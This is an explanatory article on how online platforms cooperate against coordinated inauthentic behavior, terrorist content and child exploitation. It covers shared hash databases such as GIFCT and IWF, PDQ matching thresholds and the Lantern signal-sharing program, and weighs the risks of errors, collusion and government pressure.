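# Cooperation Between Online Platforms Against Coordinated Abuse, and Its Risks of Collusion and Censorship

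## What is coordinated behavior online, and why do rival platforms share warnings about it?

Social media companies compete for the same users and advertisers, but for more than a decade they have also helped one another find abuse. They keep shared lists of banned images, tell each other about suspicious accounts and act on tips from governments. They cooperate because people who run propaganda networks, trade in child abuse images or recruit for terrorist groups often work across many services, while each company sees only what happens on its own. But the same cooperation lets a few firms, and the governments that talk to them, remove a person or a piece of writing from much of the internet at once. AI developers have recently begun to warn each other about misuse of their models, and they face a similar trade-off.

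Much of the sharing concerns *coordinated inauthentic behavior*: groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked.

### Where the term came from, and where its edges are

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, when it announced further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had used fake accounts to meddle in the 2016 US election. According to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021), the company planned to say "coordinated inauthentic activity" until it noticed that the initials were CIA.

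Facebook's definition has changed several times. The 2018 version covered pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In 2019 Facebook added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. A later version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, drops that condition but requires false identities at the center of the operation and "adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". On its face, this could include a covert network that sells fake medicine, though Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) still covers fraud and scams in a separate chapter.

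Other companies used different criteria. Twitter (now X) included in its public archive only operations it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. Google has never published a precise definition, and Reddit prefers the broad label "content manipulation", which includes spam and vote-rigging. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies differed over Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's democracy movement. Google and Twitter labeled it an influence or information operation, while Reddit considered it one-sided, low-quality content that broke no rules. So one company may warn another about activity that the second does not forbid.

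Spam, the kind of abuse most similar to coordinated behavior, is unsolicited bulk posting, usually for money. One person with one account can produce it without pretending to be anyone in particular. In practice the two overlap. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) gives the example of networks that use political topics to lure people to websites full of ads. Facebook placed these networks below its threshold for coordinated inauthentic behavior. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, promised to publish more about such gray areas. François and douek noted that no further report had appeared a year later.

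Ordinary activism is coordinated almost by definition, so platforms use the word "inauthentic" to distinguish abuse from it, but the distinction is imperfect. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved large numbers of seats for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. They did mislead the campaign. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape government surveillance. Mannocci and colleagues class them as inauthentic but harmless, and treat authenticity and harm as separate dimensions for this reason. Any rule against hiding one's identity will catch some dissidents unless someone reviews individual cases.

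The definition excludes campaigns that are open about who runs them, however large they are. A state broadcaster or ministry that openly posts flood warnings through a hundred accounts does not deceive anyone about who is speaking. A company may still restrict such a speaker on other grounds. In August 2019, for example, Twitter stopped selling advertising to state-controlled media but left their accounts up.

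Enforcement has sometimes extended beyond fake accounts. In September 2021 Facebook announced a rule against "coordinated social harm" by networks of mostly real users and immediately applied it to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021). Because the rule is based on harm, a warning shared under it involves more judgment about real people's politics than a warning about fake accounts does.

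### A hard case: volunteers with a script

In March 2019, three weeks before India's general election, a WhatsApp group of 250 supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received a message. It contained a hashtag praising Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a date and time (9 a.m.) for posting it, and a link to a document with 100 ready-made tweets. By 9:05 that day, 68 people had posted them almost 500 times. By 9:30 the hashtag was trending on Twitter across India, and it kept trending until late afternoon.

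Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Trend Alert*, joined more than 600 such groups and found 75 campaigns of this kind, 69 of which reached the nationwide trend list. They found no sign of payment, and most participants took part in only one or two campaigns, so they do not look like hired workers or bots. But someone at the center wrote the tweets and chose when to post them, and Twitter's users saw what looked like a spontaneous surge. For 42 of the 75 campaigns, supporters could also post the tweets through Modi's official app. Among the 50 most active participants, 16 described themselves as members of the party's social media wing.

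Twitter's rules at the time forbade coordinating others to engage in "artificial engagement or amplification" but allowed coordinating others to express support for a cause. Twitter had suspended workers whom Michael Bloomberg's US presidential campaign hired to post its messages, but Jakesch and colleagues saw no significant action against the Indian volunteers as of August 2020. Facebook's test would probably clear the volunteers, since they used their own accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour*, a page by ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, sets a looser standard, under which accounts need only work together toward a shared goal, whether or not they have the same manager.

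The most defensible answer is probably that the supporters were authentic but their spontaneity was not, which gives little help in deciding whether to suspend an account. The legal scholar evelyn douek called coordination and authenticity "matters of degree" in an essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020). A similar American case had the opposite outcome. In September 2020, according to *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (McGregor, 2020), Facebook and Twitter removed accounts associated with the conservative group Turning Point Action over a coordinated commenting effort. Facebook later said a marketing firm working for the group's sister organization had recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters. If anything distinguishes the two cases, it is that the teenagers hid their affiliation.

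### Content, actor, behavior

A platform can judge what someone posted, who posted it, or how the accounts acted. François (2019) drew this distinction in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* to explain why people discussing disinformation kept talking past each other. The American public worried about Russian trolls, the companies policed behavior, and governments mostly wanted to regulate content.

Each of the three calls for a different kind of *signal*, meaning a piece of information that one company passes to others as a reason to investigate. For content, the natural signal is a hash, a short string of digits computed from a file, which lets a company recognize the file without storing or sending it. Web addresses and keywords serve the same purpose for links and text. For actors, the useful signals are names, email addresses, phone numbers and other account details, along with any evidence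 tying them to an organization. In April 2018 Facebook removed pages of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) "solely because they were controlled by the IRA". For behavior, the signal is a pattern, such as accounts that all appeared on one day or many accounts posting the same text within minutes. In March 2019 Facebook took down 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines on the grounds that the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves.

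A hash identifies a known file but can't show whether the accounts posting it are coordinating. If a thousand accounts post one propaganda picture, the hash will find all thousand copies, including some posted by people who just found it funny. Facebook said in 2021 that content "isn't a reliable signal" of an influence operation, because operators reuse real people's posts and real people unwittingly share the operators' memes. Behavior is better evidence of coordination, but the case of the Indian volunteers shows that it doesn't reliably reveal deceit. Automation is not a reliable sign of coordination either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that recent studies found little or no correlation between the two.

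Every kind of signal therefore produces *false positives*, which are lawful or permitted items, accounts or users that a company wrongly flags. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten of the company's content removals was a mistake. When companies share signals, one company's mistake can spread to the others. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that lists child abuse images for internet companies to block, mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in Britain could no longer edit Wikipedia.

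### One operation on more than 30 platforms

The usual example of why companies share anyway is an operation that "spanned over 30 platforms in nine languages". The figures come from an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a team at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. On May 6, 2019 Facebook removed 16 accounts, four pages and one Instagram account that it had traced to Russia. Shortly beforehand it had given the names to the lab, and Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues (2019), in *Operation “Secondary Infektion”*, worked outward from them. (The nine languages are at least six in which the operators posted, plus Arabic, Polish and Swedish, in which they probably forged documents.)

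One of the stories they traced shows how the evidence was scattered across platforms. On August 1, 2018, a new account on the joke site funnyjunk.com posted a picture of a fake tweet in which US Senator Marco Rubio accused British intelligence of planning to use deepfakes to help the Democrats. The next day, one of the Russian-run Facebook accounts shared the picture with three groups. On August 3, an article based on it appeared simultaneously, in clumsy English, on forums in Berlin, San Francisco, Pakistan and Australia. French, German and Spanish versions followed, and three weeks after the first post, the German service of the Russian state broadcaster RT reported the accusation as real. Wherever the forums showed account histories, the account that posted the article had been created that day and never posted again.

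Each site had only a small part of the evidence. The joke site had one picture, and the Pakistani forum, which serves people interested in the civil service, had one odd article about British spies. Facebook had internal data pointing to Russia that the outside researchers could not see, but it had only a small fraction of the posts. Aleksejeva and colleagues thought that other sites, especially the blogging site Medium, held technical evidence that nobody had yet examined.

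The choice of signal mattered here too, because exchanging the names of throwaway accounts that had already been abandoned would have achieved almost nothing. *The Techniques*, a follow-up report by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, describes one account that was active for only seven minutes. Investigators could connect the posts through the forged picture, which a reverse image search found across forums, and through the accounts' habit of registering, posting once and leaving. Only the longer-lived Facebook accounts were worth naming, because they led investigators to everything else. By April 2020 Graphika had counted more than 300 platforms and forums, about ten times the original figure.

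Almost nobody read the operation's content. The main exception was a racist story planted in Germany, which a local anti-immigrant outlet worked into an article that people shared more than 3,500 times. The operation is strong evidence that each company tends to detect only the activity on its own platform, though it does rather little to show that the undetected activity causes great harm.

Not every operation is spread across so many platforms. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of posts from the months before that year's US election, most of the links between coordinated accounts on different services were between X and Telegram, while Facebook's coordinated accounts were largely separate. Companies also find some networks without outside help. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes one investigation that began with a tip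 from Google's analysts and another that Meta started by itself, into a Romanian network that also used YouTube, X and TikTok.

### How the sharing grew, and what can go wrong with it

In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which computes hashes of child abuse images so that companies can block copies. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. At the end of 2016 the large platforms announced a similar hash database for terrorist material, an idea they had at first resisted. Cooperation against election interference began less formally. In 2017 Twitter checked roughly 450 accounts that Facebook had shared from its Russia investigation and found that 22 had corresponding accounts on Twitter. From about 2018 the companies and US agencies exchanged tips informally, and few details are public. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model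 Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

This led to three forms of cooperation. A hash database is a shared list of fingerprints of known banned files, and each member checks its own uploads against it. In a threat-sharing consortium, competitors exchange signals of any kind, including account details, under agreed rules. A government referral is an official notice that some content may break a platform's own rules. The platform decides whether to act on a referral, whereas a removal order is legally binding.

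Sharing these warnings carries two dangers. One is collusion, an agreement between competitors that harms competition or users. Firms that may lawfully warn each other about a fraudster could also agree on whom to exclude or how little to spend on safety. A related worry, which does not depend on harm to competition, is what *The Rise of Content Cartels* (douek, 2020) calls a content cartel, in which platforms remove material or people together without adequate oversight. The other danger is government pressure, including the informal kind lawyers call jawboning, in which officials press a company to do something they have not ordered or could not lawfully order.

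Douek traces the terrorism database to European legislators who threatened to legislate unless companies took "voluntary" steps after the attacks in Paris and Brussels. Company executives had hesitated, partly because the label "terrorist" is far more contested than "child abuse" and some governments use it against their opponents. One technology officer predicted that once governments heard of a central database, "they would all come knocking."

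## How does a shared hash database work?

The terrorism database that company executives hesitated over in 2016 now holds about 2.4 million hashes. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs it for its member companies. The database contains only strings of digits with short labels, not the propaganda films themselves. Other organizations keep similar lists for child abuse images and for intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent. These lists work in much the same way, but they differ mainly in who decides that a file belongs on the list and whether anybody checks that decision.

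### From one company's decision to the next

Suppose a moderator at a video site reviews an upload and concludes that it is an Islamic State recruitment film. The site removes the film under its own rules and computes a hash of it. It then adds GIFCT labels for the type of file, the group behind it and the behavior involved, such as recruiting or praising an attack. The site sends the hash and labels to the database, but not the film or any information about the person who posted it.

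A day later someone uploads the same film to a file-storage service that is also a GIFCT member. The service computes a hash for each upload, checks it against the list and finds a match. In the process that GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes, a human reviewer then examines the upload, and the service acts under its own policy. It might delete the film, or leave it up because the account belongs to a museum or a news agency. It can also record in the database whether it agrees with the first company's labels.

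Adding a hash does not by itself remove anything from another company's platform. But GIFCT doesn't tell members how to use the list, so a company is free to delete every match without reviewing it. Small companies may have little choice but to do this. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups focused on free expression and privacy, warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review the material that a shared signal points to.

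Fewer companies use the database than belong to GIFCT. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, but it lists only 23 services that have connected to the database or are doing so. TikTok and Snap, which joined that year, are not among them. X, a founding member when it was called Twitter, left in 2025.

GIFCT states that nobody can turn a hash back into the original file. Its director of technology was more cautious in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023), writing that people cannot easily reverse hashes and mentioning signs that AI systems could reverse some kinds.

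### Exact copies and near copies

The lists contain two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, matches only identical files, because changing even a single pixel produces a completely different hash. False alarms are therefore extremely rare, but anyone can evade detection by saving a picture again at slightly lower quality. Thorley describes this as high precision (nearly every match is correct) and low recall (the system misses any copy that differs at all).

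A *perceptual hash* changes little when someone slightly alters an image or video, so platforms can use it to find near-copies. PhotoDNA and PDQ both produce perceptual hashes. PDQ, an algorithm for still images that Facebook released as free software in 2019, is easier to examine because its workings are public.

PDQ first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to shades of gray. It then blurs the picture and shrinks it again to 64 by 64, which removes the fine detail and most traces of compression. Next, it uses the discrete cosine transform to represent the small gray picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light and dark to fine texture. PDQ keeps 256 of the broadest patterns and turns each into a single bit, which is 1 if that pattern's value is above the median of the 256 and 0 otherwise. The result is a 256-bit hash that roughly records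 where the picture is light and dark.

To compare two hashes, a computer counts the positions at which their bits differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so the distance between them is 2. The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, as they would if each bit were random, while those of near-copies differ in far fewer. In *Similarity at scale*, Cole (2026) compares one picture with four altered versions of itself and with a different picture. The last two columns of the table apply two possible cutoffs to those distances.

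| Second picture | Bits that differ | Match if cutoff is 31? | Match if cutoff is 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 20% of its file size | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shrunk by 75% | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Noise added to 40% of pixels | 14 | Yes | No |
| Cropped by 10 pixels | 18 | Yes | No |
| A different picture | 120 | No | No |

PDQ's recommended cutoff is 31, according to the documentation of one version of the software on pkg.go.dev, a catalog of programming tools. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of the algorithm, notes that PDQ's designers had reported that a distance of 30 or less was a confident match. A stricter cutoff, such as 12, would miss the noisy and cropped copies.

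### What a threshold costs

A higher cutoff, such as 60 or 80, would catch copies that someone has altered more heavily, but the system would also begin to match pictures unrelated to the list. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), a study of systems that scan pictures on people's own devices, set PDQ's cutoff at 0.325 of the maximum distance, or about 83 bits, and 1% of harmless images triggered a match. At that rate, a billion uploads a day would produce ten million false alarms. The researchers chose the value partly to make the trade-off visible, not as advice to platforms.

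If PDQ's bits behaved like independent coin flips, two unrelated pictures would fall within the recommended cutoff of 31 bits about once in 10^37 tries. False matches come instead from pictures that share a broad layout, such as two screenshots of text or two logos on a white background. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score for how much detail it contains, and a service can use the score to ignore pictures that are nearly blank. The only way to find out how a cutoff performs is to measure distances for large numbers of real pictures, both unrelated ones and altered copies, as *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) did with about a million images.

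Even a very low error rate can produce many false matches on a large platform. Suppose a system produces one false match per ten million uploads checked against the entire list, and a platform receives a billion uploads a day. That gives 100 false matches a day, or 36,500 a year. If the same rate applied to each pair of hashes compared, and the list had 408,000 entries, the platform would face about 41 million false matches a day. An advertised error rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the reader knows whether it applies per upload or per pair of hashes.

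A hundred wrong matches a day is a bigger problem when there are few correct ones. If 10,000 uploads a day truly match, about 1% of flagged files are wrongly flagged, but if only 50 do, two-thirds are. Reviewers could check 150 files a day fairly easily, so the harm falls mainly on users of services that act on matches automatically.

### Who decides what goes on the list

Lists of child abuse images have the firmest entry rules, because the law supplies most of the definition. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), human assessors view every image and video before it goes on the list and grade its severity using the categories that British courts use in sentencing. Some cases are still hard to judge, because a picture is too close-up to interpret or the person in it could be either 17 or 19. For older teenagers, the assessors often depend on police records of victims whom investigators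 have already identified.

By the end of 2025, IWF had 3,224,085 hashes, about 175,000 of them for videos. Its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos that year. About 317,000 were new to the list, and the rest were assessed to check quality and improve existing records. According to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, the five people who check the assessments report to a different director from the rest of the hotline. This is a serious review system, though one organization runs all of it.

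The main American list belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), to which US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material. NCMEC's staff also review files before listing them. An outside firm, Concentrix, audited the list for NCMEC against the definition in US federal law and confirmed 99.99% of the files it reviewed. At the same rate, a list the size of IWF's would have about 300 wrong entries.

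GIFCT has no comparable legal definition to work from. Its criteria first covered images and videos from organizations on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State. In 2019 it added footage that attackers make of their own violence, and later attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. It now also admits material by type of behavior. At the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes had a behavior label. Three quarters of those labels were for "glorification of terrorist acts", the category that depends most on interpretation. Graphic violence accounted for 16%, recruitment and instruction for 6%, and imminent credible threats for 2%.

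The member that finds a file decides by itself whether it meets these criteria. GIFCT gives formal guidance and can create its own hashes, but according to its report for 2024, it does not store the underlying files. Other members can judge an entry only if the same material turns up on their own services. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on about 2% of hashes. Nearly all of it was agreement, which is mildly reassuring, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so nobody knows whether they would agree with the other 98%.

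The database's 2.4 million hashes represent only about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts). Each item has roughly six hashes on average because the same video can circulate in many edited versions and members use several algorithms. Footage of a killing in Udaipur, India, which the attackers released in 2022, accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the database, while a bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, which the attacker live-streamed, accounts for three. During 2025 the database grew by about 123,500 hashes, but the number of distinct items did not change, perhaps because most of the new hashes were for variants of old material or because removals canceled out the additions.

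Tech Against Terrorism, which helps smaller platforms deal with terrorist content, keeps a separate and smaller list. According to its *Understanding Hash List Sizes*, an archive of 53,990 files has allowed it to hash 213,512 pieces of content, which it classifies partly by hand and partly with machine-learning software. Unlike GIFCT, it keeps an archive of the material, so someone can check an entry later. The organization says terrorism lists are smaller than child abuse lists partly because context often determines whether a file breaks a platform's rules, and partly because the child abuse lists have decades of law and investment behind them.

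StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, works differently. It serves adults who fear that someone will share their intimate pictures. A person selects a picture on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash and sends only the hash. This appeals to users because few of them want to send the picture to another stranger, but it also means that no one reviews a picture before its hash goes on the list. A dishonest user could submit the hash of an embarrassing but ordinary news photograph, and the main safeguard would be a moderator at a participating company who looks at the match and sees that the picture isn't intimate.

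### The START review

In 2024 GIFCT asked researchers from START, a terrorism research center based at the University of Maryland, to lead a working group on what should go into the database. *Year Four Working Groups* describes a plan for about five meetings between April and October to examine the entry criteria, look for gaps and suggest additions. Representatives of member companies took part, along with experts from six government and civil society organizations. The group's report covered the state of the database, how members use it, and how well the database and its criteria work.

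The review relied on consultation. GIFCT's account of it mentions no sampling of the files behind the hashes, so the group could learn what frustrates members but had little basis for estimating how many entries are wrong. GIFCT's own staff had first sampled and reviewed hashes in 2022, the year they finished taking over management of the database from the member companies (GIFCT, 2022).

GIFCT has most clearly acknowledged the finding that members face barriers to giving feedback on hashes and using other functions of the database. GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out the group's recommendations during that year. The share of hashes with feedback was about 2% at the end of 2024 and still about 2% at the end of 2025, and GIFCT describes its entry criteria in almost the same words in both annual reports. In its hash-sharing chapter for 2025, GIFCT does not attribute any change to the review.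 It did announce a new group of members for 2026 that will look at refining the database, with subjects including audio and the sharing of web addresses. The work may simply be slow, but there is little evidence yet on whether the review made the list more accurate.

### The *Virgin Killer* case

One questionable entry on a shared list can have wide effects, as a 2008 incident involving Wikipedia shows. That December, someone reported a picture in Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 Scorpions album, to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The picture was the album's cover, a photograph of a naked young girl. IWF analysts judged it potentially illegal, and on December 5 they added the addresses of the article and of the picture's own page to the list that British internet providers used for blocking.

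To avoid blocking all of Wikipedia, several of the largest providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering servers that removed only the listed pages. This made an enormous number of people appear to be using a handful of internet addresses. Wikipedia deals with vandals who have no account by blocking their addresses. When its volunteers blocked the shared addresses, most of Britain lost the ability to edit without an account.

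The IWF's appeal process confirmed the analysts' view that the picture was potentially illegal, but the board withdrew the listing on December 9 because the picture had been around for so long and was so widely available. The board also admitted that, contrary to its aim, publicity about the listing had led many more people to look at the picture.

"Mistake" is therefore a slightly unfair word for what the analysts did. They applied a legal test to a picture without considering its history or context. IWF did not intend the damage to Wikipedia, which came from the way providers acted on the entry. IWF began hashing images only in 2015, so the 2008 entry consisted of two web addresses and could block only those pages. A hash of the picture would also have matched copies in online record shops, on fan sites and in news coverage of the dispute.

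### What hash lists miss and what they lose

A hash list works only on material that someone has already found. Companies could not use the IWF's list to detect the 317,000 images and videos added in 2025 until an analyst or the police had found them. A live-streamed attack has no hash while it is happening, which is one reason GIFCT has a separate emergency procedure. For unfamiliar child abuse material, companies increasingly use classifiers, machine-learning programs that estimate what a new picture shows. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation, surveys its members every year. In its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 41 of 57 companies used image classifiers, up from 13 in 2022.

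Altered copies can also escape detection. PDQ tolerates compression and a light crop, but mirroring a picture rearranges its light and dark areas, so a service has to compute extra hashes to catch the flipped version. Pasting the picture into a collage or filming a screen at an angle can also prevent a match. Thorley noted in 2023 that GIFCT's database could not handle audio, so it would miss an extremist speech played over new images.

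Companies can miss even an unaltered copy of a file if they use different hashing software. Of the 57 companies in the Tech Coalition's survey, 37 used PhotoDNA, 21 used a tool from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and 13 used PDQ, with some using several. A computer cannot convert one algorithm's hash into another's, so someone who lawfully holds the original file has to hash it again. The Tech Coalition has been doing this for videos with NCMEC, Google, Meta and Thorn. The project has hashed more than 784,000 videos since it began, including 435,000 in 2025. Thirteen of the 57 companies still had no video hashing.

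The loss of context is harder to fix, because a better algorithm would not help. A still from an execution video has the same hash whether a recruiter posts it, a newspaper prints it or a human rights group saves it as evidence. The label in the database describes only why the first company removed the file, so a reviewer at the second company has to look at the new post to learn its context. The Global Network Initiative's discussion also raised concerns that wrongful enforcement more often affects Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages, and that material may be impossible to recover once a platform has removed it, even when it has value as evidence.

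A hash can also stay in the database after the original file is gone. Each company deletes removed material after a set period, partly to comply with privacy law. The company that submitted the hash can then no longer check the original, although the hash will still match copies elsewhere. GIFCT says that members may choose to withdraw such hashes, but does not say that they must.

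## How do companies share signals about accounts and events?

Companies have to exchange details about people to find out whether someone who posted a banned file also has accounts on other services. The most developed system for this is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, companies shared 983,602 signals through Lantern in 2025, but fewer than 1% were details of accounts.

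### Who may join Lantern, and what they may upload

Lantern admits technology companies and, since 2024, some financial institutions, but not charities, researchers, police forces or governments. Membership is free and open to firms outside the Tech Coalition, but applicants must show that they can handle accusations responsibly. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* describes the requirements, which include staff who review cases by hand, public rules against child exploitation, a working appeals process and the ability to report crimes to NCMEC or a similar body. Existing participants also see each application before the Tech Coalition approves it, according to the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, which the consultancy BSR wrote before the launch.

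Thirty-one companies belonged to Lantern at the end of 2025. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* now lists 35 companies, with OpenAI's logo among them. In 2024, one of the 26 enrolled companies could not pass the annual compliance check and had to leave, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Three companies reported government requests for Lantern information that year. The Tech Coalition's own policy is to refuse government requests where it can and to answer only where the law requires it.

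A company may upload a signal to Lantern only if it relates to a breach of the company's own rules against child sexual exploitation. The law, Lantern's contract and the company's public privacy policy must all permit the sharing, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the problem. Someone at the company must first check the case by hand. The uploader then adds at least one tag from a common vocabulary, such as grooming, trafficking or sextortion (threatening to release intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images).

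Some signals describe material, mostly through hashes, web addresses and code words. Others describe what somebody did and usually include an email address or username. BSR notes that a signal can also contain a name, date of birth or gender.

Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, a system Meta built for organizations to share threat data. Meta hosts it for free, so one competitor runs the infrastructure that the others use. Participants can search the signals on a web page or connect their own software. In 2025, only five companies had connected their software, while 22 used the web page and four did not yet have access. Most participants therefore looked up signals manually instead of screening for them automatically. An uploader can limit a signal to chosen companies, and only the uploader can withdraw it.

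### One link, from upload to enforcement

In one case from the 2025 report, Meta found a 13-year-old girl in Brazil who appeared to have distributed abuse material and may have abused her infant sibling during a live session on another platform. Meta reported the case to NCMEC and uploaded signals to Lantern, including a link to MEGA, a cloud storage service.

MEGA's staff opened the link, confirmed that it contained abuse material and disabled it. They closed four associated accounts and found more by looking for connected activity. MEGA then uploaded its own signals about those accounts to Lantern. Discord used Meta's signals to find and ban a user who may have been involved in extortion. Brazilian police, acting on the report, searched the suspect's location and protected the infant.

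ThreatExchange itself did not close those accounts. Lantern's rules require each recipient to review a signal and find a breach of its own policies before it acts. The Tech Coalition says signals "are not decisions or conclusions". MEGA could meet this standard easily because the link led to the material itself. A username alone is harder to assess because the recipient has to find evidence on its own service.

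The Tech Coalition checks compliance through staff training, a yearly survey and an assessment of how each company protects data, so its checks depend largely on what companies report about themselves. It also chose the Brazilian case as an example of success, so the case doesn't show how often a signal produces no result. Companies reported action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025, in addition to those already handled by the companies that uploaded the signals.

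In 2025 the Tech Coalition tightened the rules for signals about children who appear to be the main perpetrators. The sharing company must take extra care to establish that sharing is necessary, and the Tech Coalition helps it send the signal only to the company directly concerned.

### Why so few signals concern accounts

The number of signals more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number containing account information fell by 87%.

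| Type of signal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 (48%) | 574,702 (58%) |
| Hashes | 101,285 (34%) | 369,230 (38%) |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 (0.1%) | 32,729 (3%) |
| Account information | 52,761 (18%) | 6,941 (0.7%) |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 |

The Tech Coalition acknowledges the fall and wants companies to upload several details about each offender, but it doesn't explain the cause. One possible reason is that the Coalition began encouraging small, carefully checked uploads instead of bulk ones in 2024. The raw counts also exaggerate the imbalance, because a single website can yield thousands of links, while one username may represent an investigator's entire case.

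Signals about a person's conduct are nearly all account details. In 2025, account details were 2,283 of the 2,375 signals that companies tagged as grooming and 1,173 of the 1,215 tagged as sextortion. Coordinated behavior is similar, because evidence of coordination has to identify the accounts involved. An operator can easily write new text and make new pictures for every site, but is more likely to reuse phone numbers, email addresses and payment accounts. Suppose one platform finds 40 suspicious accounts registered with a small set of email addresses, and 15 accounts on a second platform used the same addresses. The second platform might see nothing odd about its 15 accounts until it learns of the other 40.

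How well signal sharing works depends on which details the companies exchange. The list of accounts that Facebook gave Twitter in 2017 produced few matches. In a Lantern pilot in 2024, one company took action against 73.5% of the usernames that another sent it. Offenders on the sender's platform had been telling customers to contact them under those usernames on the recipient's platform, so the sender knew exactly which accounts the recipient should look for.

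Account details are useful to share because they identify someone, but this also makes them hard to share lawfully. Unlike a company that shares the hash of an abuse image, one that shares an email address with a grooming tag is accusing a particular person of a serious crime, usually without that person's knowledge. European data protection law treats the address as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing it, and the rules are stricter for data about criminal offenses. Hashing the address doesn't solve the problem, because any recipient that already has the address can compute the same hash, and the match still singles out one person.

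American law generally allows an online service to give account details to another private company, but it restricts disclosure of the contents of private messages. A recipient may therefore get a username without the conversation that made the account suspicious, which makes Lantern's review rule more important but harder to follow.

### Payment companies as recipients

People who commit sextortion or sell abuse material often need a way to collect money. In August 2024 the Tech Coalition began a pilot in which Meta, Snap and MEGA could send signals to the payment companies Cash App, PayPal and Western Union. According to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*, the technology companies shared 1,935 signals, which helped start 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals. Several signals can concern the same case, so this ratio probably understates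 how useful they were.

The payment companies worked from a separate database and could not see Lantern's other signals. Technology companies could send them a signal only after confirming that a case involved money. The most useful signals contained the date and amount of a known transaction. Others gave investigators too little context. In one case in the 2025 report, Meta's signals helped Block, the owner of Cash App, find 18 connected accounts that it suspected of buying or selling abuse material. Without those signals, the payments would have been hard to tell from ordinary transfers.

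Lantern has since made financial institutions a permanent part of the program, but they still only receive signals. The restriction protects customers, for whom losing access to payments can be worse than losing a social media profile. It also keeps useful information out of the program, because payment companies often know a customer's legal name and where the money went, which social media companies usually don't. Cash App can learn from Meta that someone may be an extortionist, but it can't use Lantern to tell Meta about the other accounts that person controls.

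### GIFCT's procedure for attacks

Sharing of this kind can take days or weeks, which is too slow when an attacker is broadcasting a murder. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT's members responded by creating the Incident Response Framework, an emergency procedure for attacks with a significant online element.

In September 2025, GIFCT (2025) announced a revision that gave the framework three types of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker or accomplice has produced footage or other media of the attack. GIFCT's Operating Board must approve it, and members can then add the material to the hash database under a label for that event. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who were very active online but did not record the attack. An Incident Advisory covers events that are unclear or have no obvious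 end. Members receive background on the attack and the attacker from public sources, advice from outside experts and, afterward, a bulletin on the ideology involved. GIFCT has also translated extremist slogans and slurs for them.

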